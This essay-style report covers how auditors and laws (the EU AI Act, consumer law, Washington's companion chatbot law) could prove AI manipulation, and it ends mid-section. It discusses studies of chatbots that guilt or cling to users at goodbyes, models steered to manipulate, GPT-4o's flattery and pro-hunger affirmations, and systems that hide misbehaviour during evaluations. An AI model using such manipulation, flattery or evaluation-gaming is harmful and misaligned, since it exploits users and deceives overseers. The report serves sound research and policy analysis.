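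People who stayed longer didn't necessarily want to stay. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to one of the tactics, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Some were being polite, while others protested, as in "Are you threatening me?" Such a protest still counts as engagement when engagement is measured by the number of messages. The participants had also said goodbye because the study told them to, and they had no history with the chatbot, so the effect on regular users could be larger or smaller.

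In the last experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated the app. When the chatbot refused to let the user go or claimed to need her, readers were more likely to say they would stop using the app and warn others about it. The hint about missing something, the tactic that kept people longest, did not significantly increase either response, though readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. An official who relies on complaints would therefore hear mostly about clingy and threatening chatbots and might never hear about this tactic.

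### Where the intent came from

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" a person's capacity to reason. But they measure cues and changes of mind, and neither measure depends on whether anyone acted deliberately. They didn't need to detect intent because they had given the AI its goal. An auditor who used the same measures on a store's AI assistant would not know the assistant's goal.

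The experiments do show that instructions affect how often cues appear. In additional conversations with simulated users, the judge found cues in 1.9% of replies when Gemini was only helping the user decide, 22.3% under non-explicit steering and 64.5% under explicit steering. These rates are more than twice those with real participants, which should concern auditors who rely on simulated shoppers. The 1.9% rate suggests that the judge rarely flags ordinary helpful replies by mistake, though it may wrongly flag one-sided arguments more often.

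Non-explicit steering is probably closest to how an ordinary store would instruct its assistant. The store might tell the assistant to favour the store's own grinder and not to lie, without mentioning fear or guilt. Gemini still produced cues in 8.8% of its replies under instructions like these. So an auditor who found nothing objectionable in the store's system prompt could not conclude that the assistant puts no pressure on shoppers, because the instruction to favour the grinder would give it a reason to do so.

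To test whether Gemini itself intended to change people's minds, in Ward and colleagues' sense, researchers would have to check whether it stopped using cues once a participant clearly agreed with it. Over half of the public policy participants began neutral or on the side Gemini was arguing for, so researchers could start by comparing how Gemini replied to participants who already agreed with it and to those who disagreed. This would be weak evidence, because people who agree also write different messages, which could themselves change Gemini's replies.

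It is even less clear who, if anyone, intended the tactics in the companion apps. De Freitas and colleagues say the apps exploit the moment when users say goodbye, and they take the absence of such tactics in Flourish as evidence that design intent matters. But Flourish is a single app that differs from the others in many ways. They also acknowledge that they don't know whether the tactics come from optimisation, developers' prompts or side effects of fine-tuning. On Character.ai, users create the characters, so the clinginess may have come from another user. An auditor could check whether an app uses these lines only at goodbyes by sending it ordinary messages at the same point in the conversation. If the character is possessive all the time, it is probably playing a role. If it becomes possessive only when the user tries to leave, it looks more like someone, or some selection process, has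 tuned the product to keep people talking.

### Cue counts as a substitute for effects

Suppose that in 60 of every 100 farewells, one companion app tells users they are leaving too soon, and that in 30 of every 100, another hints that they will miss something. If the tactics had the same effects as in the experiment, the first app would gain about 60 × (0.98 − 0.23) = 45 extra messages per 100 farewells, and the second about 30 × (3.60 − 0.23) = 101. An auditor who ranked the apps by their propensity to use these tactics would place the first higher, although the second would have the larger effect.

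She could weight each cue by its measured effect, but the weights would hold only for the situation in which that effect was measured. A promise of one more remark delays someone who is leaving a chat, but there is no reason to expect it to sell grinders or change anyone's view of facial recognition. The correlations from the Gemini study would make even worse weights. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with fewer changed beliefs, so an assistant could lower its score by frightening people more often. A better approach is to count cues on the live system to see which ones it uses, then test those cues on recruited participants, much as De Freitas and colleagues did.

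The public policy result is compatible with a real effect of manipulative cues, even though the difference was not statistically significant. Explicit steering flipped about 49% of beliefs and non-explicit steering about 46%. With around 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 3 points higher for non-explicit steering to nearly 10 points higher for explicit steering. This is evidence against a very large effect, but not against one that would matter in an election. Before rounding, explicit steering also had the higher rate on all 12 measures in the table, although only three of the differences were significant. The measures are not independent, because the same people contributed to several of them, but one would not expect this pattern if the instructions had no effect.

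The result also doesn't show how manipulation compares with its absence, because Gemini used cues in both conditions. If the cues had been spread evenly and independently over five replies, about 84% of participants under explicit steering and about 37% of those under non-explicit steering would have seen at least one. A cue might have most of its effect the first time it appears, in which case tripling the number of cues would add little even if the first one mattered.

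To show that two versions of an assistant have the same effect, an auditor should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. With a limit of 3 percentage points, the donation result in the Gemini study would just pass, since its interval runs from about −2.8 to +2.9, but the result for flipped beliefs would fail. Passing would not show whether frightening people or making them feel guilty is an acceptable way to influence them.

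## What laws and developers' rules ask an auditor to prove

The most direct legal rule on manipulative AI systems is Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which bans some of them outright. The European Commission's original 2021 wording, which Grady (2022) quotes in *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, would have required an auditor to prove purpose, because it covered systems that use subliminal techniques "in order to materially distort a person's behavior" in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm.

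A later draft of the EU AI Act replaced "in order to" with "with the objective to or the effect of". In June 2023, the European Parliament added purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques to the ban on subliminal ones. The text that became law in 2024 keeps both changes, so an auditor can prove either an aim or an effect. But the auditor must now also prove that the technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The harm can now be financial, but it has to be significant.

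### The elements of Article 5(1)(a)

| What the auditor must show | Criterion | Evidence in the grinder example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone supplied or used the system | None | The store's website |
| The system deployed a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Process-based, though "purposefully" suggests intent | The message and the stock record |
| The technique had the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour | Intent-based or effect-based | The store's instructions, or an experiment |
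| It appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision | Effect-based | What shoppers believed about the stock |
| They took a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Effect-based | Sales with and without the message |
| Significant harm followed or was reasonably likely | Effect-based | Debts and other losses |

The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025) combine the third, fourth and fifth rows into one condition. An auditor must show that every condition is met, and that there is a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour and from that behaviour to the harm. The guidelines are non-binding, as Pingen (2025) notes in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. They recommend reading the prohibition narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million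 or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The grinder message would probably not meet the threshold for harm, because a shopper who pays €80 for a grinder she didn't need has hardly suffered a significant loss, especially if she can return it. The European Commission tells authorities to consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how vulnerable the affected people are and how many of them there are. But it also writes that the individual effects should be "material and significant in each case". On that reading, a store could take €80 from each of ten thousand shoppers without reaching the threshold.

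The harm requirement also excludes manipulation that helps its target. The European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It falls outside the ban because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit to their health outweighs it. Many philosophers would still call this manipulation, as they would Irving's tactics for keeping Tonya away from her abusive partner. Article 5(1)(a) therefore covers only some of what an auditor might reasonably call manipulative.

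### "Purposefully", without anyone's purpose

The European Commission reads "purposefully" as covering techniques that "are designed or objectively aim" to influence people in a manner that undermines their autonomy. This reading is looser than the intent requirement that the word seems to bring back. The Commission adds that the ban covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. A system might learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples of them, or because they earn reward in training on human feedback. The Commission cites the 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues for the first explanation.

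The ban therefore seems to cover both the A/B-tested grinder message and an assistant that copies pushy salesmen, if they cause enough harm. It exempts manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided the company took appropriate precautions against any reasonably likely significant harm. Similarly, a model that invents facts by accident may not be using a deceptive technique if the company warned its users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

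The European Commission doesn't explain how to distinguish a learned technique from an accident. An auditor with query access could check whether a shopping assistant gives false stock counts mainly when a shopper hesitates. If the assistant was only guessing, its errors should be about as common with shoppers who have already decided. An assistant that imitates salesmen might also give hesitant shoppers more false counts, but the auditor wouldn't need to rule out imitation because the Commission's reading covers it.

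She could instead try to prove an objective. According to the European Commission, the objective may belong to the provider that supplies the system, to the deployer that uses it, or to the system itself, because the Act's definition of AI systems includes implicit objectives. Proving the system's own objective raises the difficulties of attributing aims to machines, but an auditor can usually avoid them by proving an effect. The Commission calls a company's intent to distort behaviour a "sufficient, but not a necessary, condition" for the ban to apply. However, intent can be sufficient only for the element that mentions objectives, since the Commission's own list makes the other conditions compulsory. If a memo showed that the store's manager had ordered false stock counts, it would prove his intent, but the auditor would still have to show that significant harm was likely.

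### Likely effects and foreseeable harm

The auditor doesn't have to wait until people have been harmed. The European Commission requires evidence that the effects are "likely or capable to materialise", and it accepts existing scientific knowledge as well as information about how the system affects people in real life. An experiment on one companion app might help to show that the same tactic works in another. But "likely" and "capable" are different standards, and the auditor needs much less evidence if capability is enough. A message that persuades three extra shoppers in a hundred to buy is capable of changing a choice, though it is unlikely to change any particular shopper's.

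A plausible causal link is also easier to establish than the cause of one person's purchase. If one of the store's 33 buyers complains, the official need not show that she was among the three who would otherwise have left. He can ask how the message would affect an average member of the group that the store targeted. The European Commission borrows this approach from consumer law, which treats the average consumer as a legal benchmark rather than a statistic. A court judges the typical reaction, using behavioural research if it has any. When a system tailors its messages to individuals, an average makes little sense, and authorities may examine particular people instead.

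Harm is judged by what the company could have foreseen. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, does not require the company to have intended the harm. It excludes distortions that come from outside the system and are beyond the company's control. The European Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and encourages some of them to exercise to the point of a heart attack. The ban applies if such a result was reasonably likely and the company took no suitable precautions, even if it only wanted people to be healthy.

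An auditor therefore needs to know what tests the company ran, what the results were and what the company changed. This is close to asking whether the company was careless, and companies leave more records of their precautions than of their motives. The European Commission adds that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion about causation, but does not say in which direction. If opacity counted in the company's favour, companies would have a reason to keep their systems hard to understand.

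The European Commission's guidelines also list, as an example of a deceptive technique, a system that learns to detect an evaluation, suspends its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. Such a system deceives the auditor, who would still need evidence from outside the evaluation to prove the deception and would also have to show that significant harm is likely.

### Enforcement by the end of 2026

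The ban has applied since February 2025, but the Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act only on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which concerned the safety and security of general-purpose models and their training data. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. None of these steps applied Article 5(1)(a), and no published decision appears to do so. Nobody yet knows whether courts will accept the Commission's reading of "purposefully".

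A regulator with a good case could obtain far more than an ordinary customer can. According to Help Net Security, the AI Office can request technical documentation for general-purpose models, evaluate them, demand corrections and issue fines. However, which office would handle the grinder case depends on who built the assistant. Mondaq explains that the AI Office oversees systems that a company builds on its own model and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities oversee the rest, which would include a small store's assistant that runs on a rented model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority, so the official's folder of screenshots could plausibly start a case.

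Two newer bans in Article 5 are worded very differently. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a company may not supply a system if producing such material is its intended purpose, or if its design makes such output a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company lacks adequate safeguards. An auditor can test whether an outcome is reproducible by asking the system for it repeatedly, within the legal limits on handling such material.

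Under a similar rule for manipulation, an auditor would check whether a store's assistant reliably produces false stock counts in ordinary use and whether the store has done enough to stop it. Nobody would have to prove an objective. But the image bans are easier to apply, because an investigator can recognise most of what they prohibit by looking at the output. A message about stock looks the same whether it is true or false, and an auditor who relied on cues alone could mistake the frightening but accurate warning about the grinder's motor for manipulation. The rule would therefore have to name practices that an auditor can check against facts outside the conversation.

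### Consumer law that needs no intent

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make the average consumer make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. The directive expressly allows courts to act without proof of intention, negligence or actual loss, and it does not require significant harm. The European Commission notes that the EU's Court of Justice has held that accurate information can mislead if a business presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision.

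A false stock count is therefore much more useful to the official under the directive than under the AI Act. For a case under the directive, he needs the screenshot, the store's inventory and a reason to think that an average shopper would be more likely to buy if she believed stock was low. The store could not defend itself by saying that a language model made up the number.

Even this law sometimes mentions purpose. The directive's blacklist of practices that are always unfair includes falsely stating that a product will be available only for a very limited time "in order to elicit an immediate decision". "Decide today" fits this entry closely, but it is unclear whether the assistant or anyone at the store had that aim. An official who can't prove the purpose can still use the general ban on misleading practices, but must then show the likely effect on shoppers, which the blacklist doesn't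 require.

American law takes a similar approach to deception. In a 1983 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, set out three elements. A claim, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. The FTC judges it from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, or of a reasonable member of the group the seller targeted. The claim, omission or practice must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the seller intended to deceive or that anyone was actually deceived.

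Intent can still make the case easier to prove. The FTC presumes that an explicit claim such as "only two left" is material. For an implied claim, it infers materiality if there is evidence that the seller meant to imply it. This is sensible, because a seller is unlikely to imply something he thinks shoppers will ignore. But the inference relies on the seller's judgement about shoppers, and a language model's tendency to imply scarcity is weaker evidence of what matters to shoppers. An A/B test in which the implied claim raised sales would be better evidence, regardless of intent.

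These rules work best against influence that relies on a false belief. They are harder to apply to an assistant that always finds a true reason to recommend the store's own grinder. An auditor might argue that the store misled shoppers by not disclosing the assistant's commercial bias. She would have to show that the bias exists, for example by swapping the two products' features, and that reasonable shoppers would think the advice was impartial. The experiment by Tang and colleagues on unlabelled advertising suggests that many shoppers would think so.

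### Washington's law on companion chatbots

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mainly targets pressure that involves no false claim. The law covers companion chatbots, and its rules on manipulation apply only if the operator knows that the user is under 18 or directs the chatbot at minors. The operator must take reasonable measures to prohibit "manipulative engagement techniques", which it describes as those that "cause" the chatbot to take part in an emotional relationship with the user or to extend one. Ordinary customer-service bots are exempt, so the law would not apply to the grinder assistant unless it began to befriend shoppers.

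The general definition doesn't require a purpose, because "cause" describes an effect. Oddly, the required effect is on what the chatbot does. Read literally, the definition is met if the technique leads the chatbot to carry on an emotional relationship with the minor, even if the minor doesn't become attached or suffer harm. An auditor could see that relationship in a transcript.

The law then gives eight examples. Three mention purpose: excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use", outputs "designed to promote isolation from family or friends" or similar dependence, and statements "designed to discourage taking breaks" or to suggest that the minor needs to return often. The other five describe conduct more directly, such as acting out a romantic relationship, encouraging a minor to hide things from her parents, and simulating distress when she wants to leave.

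This difference matters for the goodbye tactics that De Freitas and colleagues tested. A chatbot that claims to suffer when the user leaves fits the example about simulated distress, and an auditor can prove it by saying goodbye and reading the reply. A promise of one more remark works through curiosity, so it doesn't fit that example. The closest match is the example about discouraging breaks, which requires a purpose. This tactic kept people talking longest in the experiment, but is therefore among the hardest to bring under the list. An auditor could still argue that it falls under the general definition, since the list begins with "including", but she would then have to show that promising another remark prolongs an *emotional* relationship.

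The law doesn't specify who has to do the designing. The operator may never have seen the sentence that the model produced. A court could treat "designed to" as a description of the statement itself, much as the European Commission treats "objectively aim". Or it could require evidence of what the company wanted. An auditor would then need design records for three examples and only transcripts for the other five.

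She must also show that the operator failed to take reasonable measures against these techniques. The original version of the Washington State Legislature's *HB 2225* required operators to prohibit the techniques outright, so one bad reply might have been enough to show a violation, but the final version requires only reasonable measures. Suppose she poses as a 15-year-old and says goodbye 200 times, and the chatbot acts hurt in six of its replies. The law doesn't say how often this can happen before the operator's measures count as unreasonable, so she would need to know what filters and tests the company used. In *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), testimony submitted while the bill was before the legislature, the Reason Foundation objected that the bill's terms were too vague and called for objective requirements based on specific product features.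 The objection is fair for the "designed to" examples and for "reasonable measures", but less so for the example about a user who wants to end a conversation, which describes a trigger and a response.

A violation of Washington's AI companion chatbot law counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's consumer protection law, and users can sue, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) reports that Oregon also restricts manipulative engagement techniques, but California's companion law has no equivalent prohibition.

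The European Commission proposed a related rule for minors on 17 September 2026. It would require providers to avoid features that simulate interpersonal relations where these are likely to create emotional dependencies (Zarkos, 2026, *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act*). This criterion is based on effect and doesn't mention purpose, but the effect is difficult to measure. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks how a provider can test for harm that may emerge only over time. A 15-minute experiment can show that a tactic delays a goodbye, but researchers would probably have to follow users for months to show that it makes a teenager dependent. It would also be unethical for researchers to expose some of those users to a feature they expected to be harmful.

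### How prosecutors proved the intent behind an algorithm

Some laws require proof of intent, and prosecutors have enforced at least one of them against someone who acted through software. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction of commodities trader Michael Coscia for fraud and spoofing. The law defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution."

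Coscia's program first placed a small order that he wanted someone to accept, such as an offer to sell at slightly above the market price. It then placed much larger orders to buy, which made demand appear to be rising. The program cancelled the large orders when another trader accepted the small one, when anyone began to fill the large ones, or after a fraction of a second. It could then do the same in the opposite direction.

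Fast traders legitimately cancel orders all the time, so Coscia's cancellations proved little on their own. Prosecutors compared his large orders with his small ones and with other traders' orders. On one exchange, traders filled about 36% of his small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. Less than 1% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders. The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia wanted software that used the large orders as decoys and avoided filling them.

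The strongest part of this evidence is the rule for orders that someone had begun to fill. A trader who wants to buy welcomes a seller, but the program withdrew as soon as one appeared. An auditor looks for similar evidence when she checks whether an assistant keeps pressing a shopper who has already agreed to buy. In both cases, the system's response to success shows its aim. Comparing Coscia with other traders also helped to rule out an innocent explanation, and an auditor could likewise compare the store's assistant with those of other stores.

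Coscia told his programmer, Park, what he wanted, and Park wrote it down as rules. If Coscia had instead trained a system to make money, and it had learned to use decoys on its own, the trading records could have been identical. Park could have testified only that the system was rewarded for profit, which is what any trader wants. Unless Coscia then noticed the decoys and kept using them, it would be hard to find a person who intended to cancel the orders.

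Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin address this gap in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that current AI programs don't have intentions as people do, so laws that depend on intention might let those who use such programs escape liability. They propose holding AI systems, and through those systems the people and companies that design and deploy them, to objective standards. The law could presume that a system intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it could ignore intention and require reasonable care to reduce risks. The law already applies both methods to people.

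In the store's case, the auditor would ask what a careful company would have expected from an assistant trained on sales. She could use published research, the store's test results and the complaints it received, without needing a theory of machine minds. The proposal is attractive for harms that are easy to recognise, such as a false statement that ruins someone's reputation. It is less complete for manipulation, because an honest assistant also foreseeably affects what people buy. A presumption that every system intends the sales it foreseeably makes would apply equally to a truthful explanation of the warranty, so the law would still have to specify which methods of selling are unacceptable.

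In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Cass Sunstein defines manipulation as a form of trickery that doesn't respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This definition is mainly process-based, though "trickery" suggests intent. Sunstein supports a right not to be manipulated, but he has warned that a general legal ban could be vague and too broad. He favours starting with particular practices, especially those that take people's money or time without their clear agreement, such as hidden fees and subscriptions that are easy to start and hard to cancel.

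An auditor can check practices like these by trying to cancel a subscription and counting the steps. But this approach covers only the tricks that lawmakers have thought of, and companies can invent new ones. It would work very well against false stock counts but do little about an assistant that finds a true but irrelevant fact to frighten each shopper with.

### Developers' own rules

AI companies have also published rules about manipulation. Outsiders usually cannot enforce these rules directly, although in the United States a company that breaks a public promise may be committing deception. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how the companies' models should behave. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability thresholds at which the company should take extra precautions. Companies sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI voluntarily,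 but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Rule | Main criterion | What it applies to | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec, on agendas | Intent-based, with examples of methods | The model's conduct | One-sided advice, but not whose agenda it serves |
| Anthropic's constitution, on rational agency | Process-based | The model's conduct | False urgency and irrelevant emotional appeals |
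| Anthropic's constitution, on disclosure | Process-based, from the model's own viewpoint | The model's conduct | How people react when someone else discloses the influence |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Effect-based | The model's capabilities | Changes in belief and behaviour in experiments |
| EU Code of Practice | Mostly effect-based, with attention to hidden influence | The company's management of risk | The company's reports, if it shares them |

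Under the Model Spec, the assistant must never steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, whether through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, selective emphasis or other means. The rule works well enough as guidance, since a model can follow an instruction to present both grinders fairly, but an auditor can't establish a violation from biased advice alone. Suppose a store uses OpenAI's model and tells it to favour the store's own brand. An auditor who swaps the products' features may find that the advice is biased, but the store could reply that the agenda is its own, not the model's. To decide whether the assistant broke the rule, the auditor would have to see the store's instructions and rule out a bias from the model's training. Other parts of the Model Spec, such as those on honesty, may still prohibit what the assistant wrote.

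Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their rational agency, and should appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Businesses that build on Claude may not turn it against users' interests, for example by creating false urgency. If Claude told a store's customers "Only two left, decide today" when the warehouse was full, an auditor could report a violation without knowing what Claude or the store intended. Relevance is harder to judge, for the reasons Noggle gave in 1996, but the auditor could still check whether a fear that Claude raised had any basis.

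The constitution adds a rule of thumb that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This is useful to a person, and perhaps to a model, because they can apply it during a conversation to a method that no list mentions. An auditor can't observe whether Claude would be comfortable. She could ask it, but a model's answers about itself depend heavily on its training, as the *AuditBench* experiments showed.

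The auditor could get closer with an experiment in which she discloses the influence herself. Half the participants would talk to the assistant as usual, and the other half would also see an accurate note about its method, such as "This deadline appears because it increases sales." If the influence disappears for the second group, it probably depended on people not knowing about the method. But as with Smith and colleagues' warnings, people may be reacting to the commercial interest the note reveals rather than to the method, so she would also need a comparison in which the assistant gives honest reasons and a note discloses the same commercial interest.

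The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets a threshold for models that can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. A model can meet it without intending anything or having manipulated anyone yet. A store's assistant that used false urgency to sell grinders would not come near the threshold, however many it sold. Outsiders could run an experiment like Akbulut and colleagues' to measure how far a model changes minds compared with written arguments. They would then have to estimate how a difference of a few percentage points in a laboratory would translate into severe harm in an election or a financial market, and the framework provides no formula for that.

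The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies with the most advanced models must assess. The Code describes this risk as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions, with particular emphasis on long conversations and on influence that people can't reasonably detect. The word "strategic" suggests a purpose, but companies must assess what a model would enable, so they can't dismiss the risk by showing that they mean well.

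An auditor who works from the Code would examine whether the company looked for the risk properly, which requires access to the company's evaluations as well as its model. The AI Office can demand that access. According to Mondaq, its first information requests to companies covered independent external evaluations of their models as well as safety and security. A university researcher with a customer account lacks that power, but she can repeat a published evaluation and report whether she gets the same result.

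## The GPT-4o sycophancy episode judged by each criterion

In its Model Spec, OpenAI also instructs its models not to be sycophantic. In April 2025, it released a version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later published more about the causes than companies usually do, so we can check what outsiders could have known at the time.

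### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes how the company released the update and then reversed it. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company had decided that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

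Meanwhile, users were posting examples of the flattery. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) says she asked for feedback on an outline and was told that her material was "absolutely pivotal" and her instincts were great. Another user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More disturbingly, ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on DeepLearning.AI.

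In this kind of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write replies that score highly. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including changes to memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

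OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, was much vaguer. OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". It didn't mention the new reward signal, or that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off before release, or that it had gone ahead because users in a small A/B test liked the model.

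### Who or what aimed at flattery

There is no good evidence that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to flatter people, which its own Model Spec discouraged, but it did want them to come back. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the share of users returning daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. Four employees said that people in the A/B test preferred the new version, which the company called HH, and were more likely to return to it each day. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company tracks returns because they show that ChatGPT is useful. Wanting users to return is reasonable and is not in itself manipulative.

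OpenAI replaced the withdrawn update with a version from March, known as GG. On 27 April, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, chief executive Sam Altman had written that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates, and that OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding. If so, OpenAI knowingly accepted some flattery as a side effect of something it wanted, which resembles Ashton's oblique intent. The flattery was presumably milder than in the withdrawn update, since OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced.

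The training incentive is better documented. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (Meng, 2026), a letter to *Science*, calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of rewards derived from what users prefer. However, this may not have been an instrumental control incentive over users' feelings. If the new signal predicted ratings from past conversations, no live user reacted to the replies during training, so the model could not have earned more reward by influencing one. The A/B test did involve live users, and HH won partly because of how they responded to it. The incentive to please real people is therefore clearest in OpenAI's choice between versions, as it is in the store's choice between grinder messages.

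The model itself is the least understood part of the episode. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that it "so clearly has different goals" from the ones OpenAI wanted. The flattering replies don't establish that, because they could come from a learned habit. Ward and colleagues' definition would require testing whether the praise stopped once approval was certain, and neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions such a test. OpenAI also reported no sign that GPT-4o singled out susceptible users the way Williams and colleagues' chatbots did.

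In April 2025, someone with only the outputs could have shown that ChatGPT was breaking a published rule, but could not have known about the new reward signal or the A/B test results. Some additional evidence misled the people who obtained it. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) reproduces instructions that a hacker extracted from ChatGPT before and after OpenAI's first fix. The old prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to avoid sycophantic flattery. The old phrase therefore looked like the cause of the sycophancy, but OpenAI later confirmed that it wasn't, and other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer.

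### What OpenAI had checked

On Klenk's account, carelessness depends on whether OpenAI would have chosen another version if it had known that this one's praise gave users no reason to think well of their work. OpenAI could not have learned this from most of its release checks. It ran automated evaluations of skills such as maths and coding, and of chat performance and personality. Its safety evaluations mainly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The A/B test recorded ratings, preferences and usage. No release check specifically measured sycophancy. The remaining check was by expert testers, who talked to the model to see how it behaved, but OpenAI overrode their doubts because the evaluation and A/B test results were good.

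The problem was probably foreseeable. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. But it may be fairer to call OpenAI sloppy than indifferent, because a completely indifferent company would not have employed those testers or withdrawn a version that users in the A/B test had liked.

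How fair it is to call OpenAI reckless depends on what the testers told the people who approved the release. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. Both statements could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. If the decision-makers read the discussion, they took a known risk for the sake of better figures, which is close to the recklessness in Baron's definition.

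No collection of ChatGPT's replies could have resolved this, or revealed that OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, which outsiders learned on 2 May. A few days later, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), Adler asked what such a test would have shown if OpenAI had run it. He had told Goldman that training a model against sycophancy might teach it only to avoid sycophancy when people would notice.

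### Whether flattery bypasses reason

Like the grinder message, flattery doesn't literally bypass reason. Goldman could have drawn a sound conclusion about her outline if ChatGPT had praised only good ones, but she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. If it wouldn't, its praise was no evidence that the outline was good, just as a stock warning is no evidence of scarcity if it appears even when the warehouse is full.

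An auditor with query access could have submitted strong and weak outlines during the few days that HH was available and compared the praise. Someone with only the posted replies had weaker evidence. The praise for a soggy cereal cafe suggests that quality had little effect on the model's response, but people post the most ridiculous replies they get, so a collection of them can't show how often the model praised bad ideas.

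The user who requested affirmations about hunger got what they asked for, but Goldman, who had asked for feedback, did not. Writing the affirmations could be dangerous, but it didn't trick the user about what they were getting. A thumbs-up doesn't show that someone wanted unearned praise, because people usually rate a reply without knowing whether the praise is deserved. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a description of sycophantic models as ones that may "exploit quirks in the human evaluators" to look better without improving their answers. If that happened, the process was faulty even though users approved of it.

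It is harder to say whether the influence was hidden. Many users noticed the tone at once, but they could not have known that OpenAI had added other users' ratings to the training. People can also mistake praise for an impartial opinion. In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), participants often described flattering chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

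Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that sycophantic replies affect people even when they recognise them as sycophantic. In the experiment that comes closest to testing this, researchers told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. The flattery changed both groups' judgements by about the same amount. But knowing that an AI wrote a reply is different from knowing that it would have praised you anyway, so a warning about sycophancy might still help.

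### What anyone measured in users

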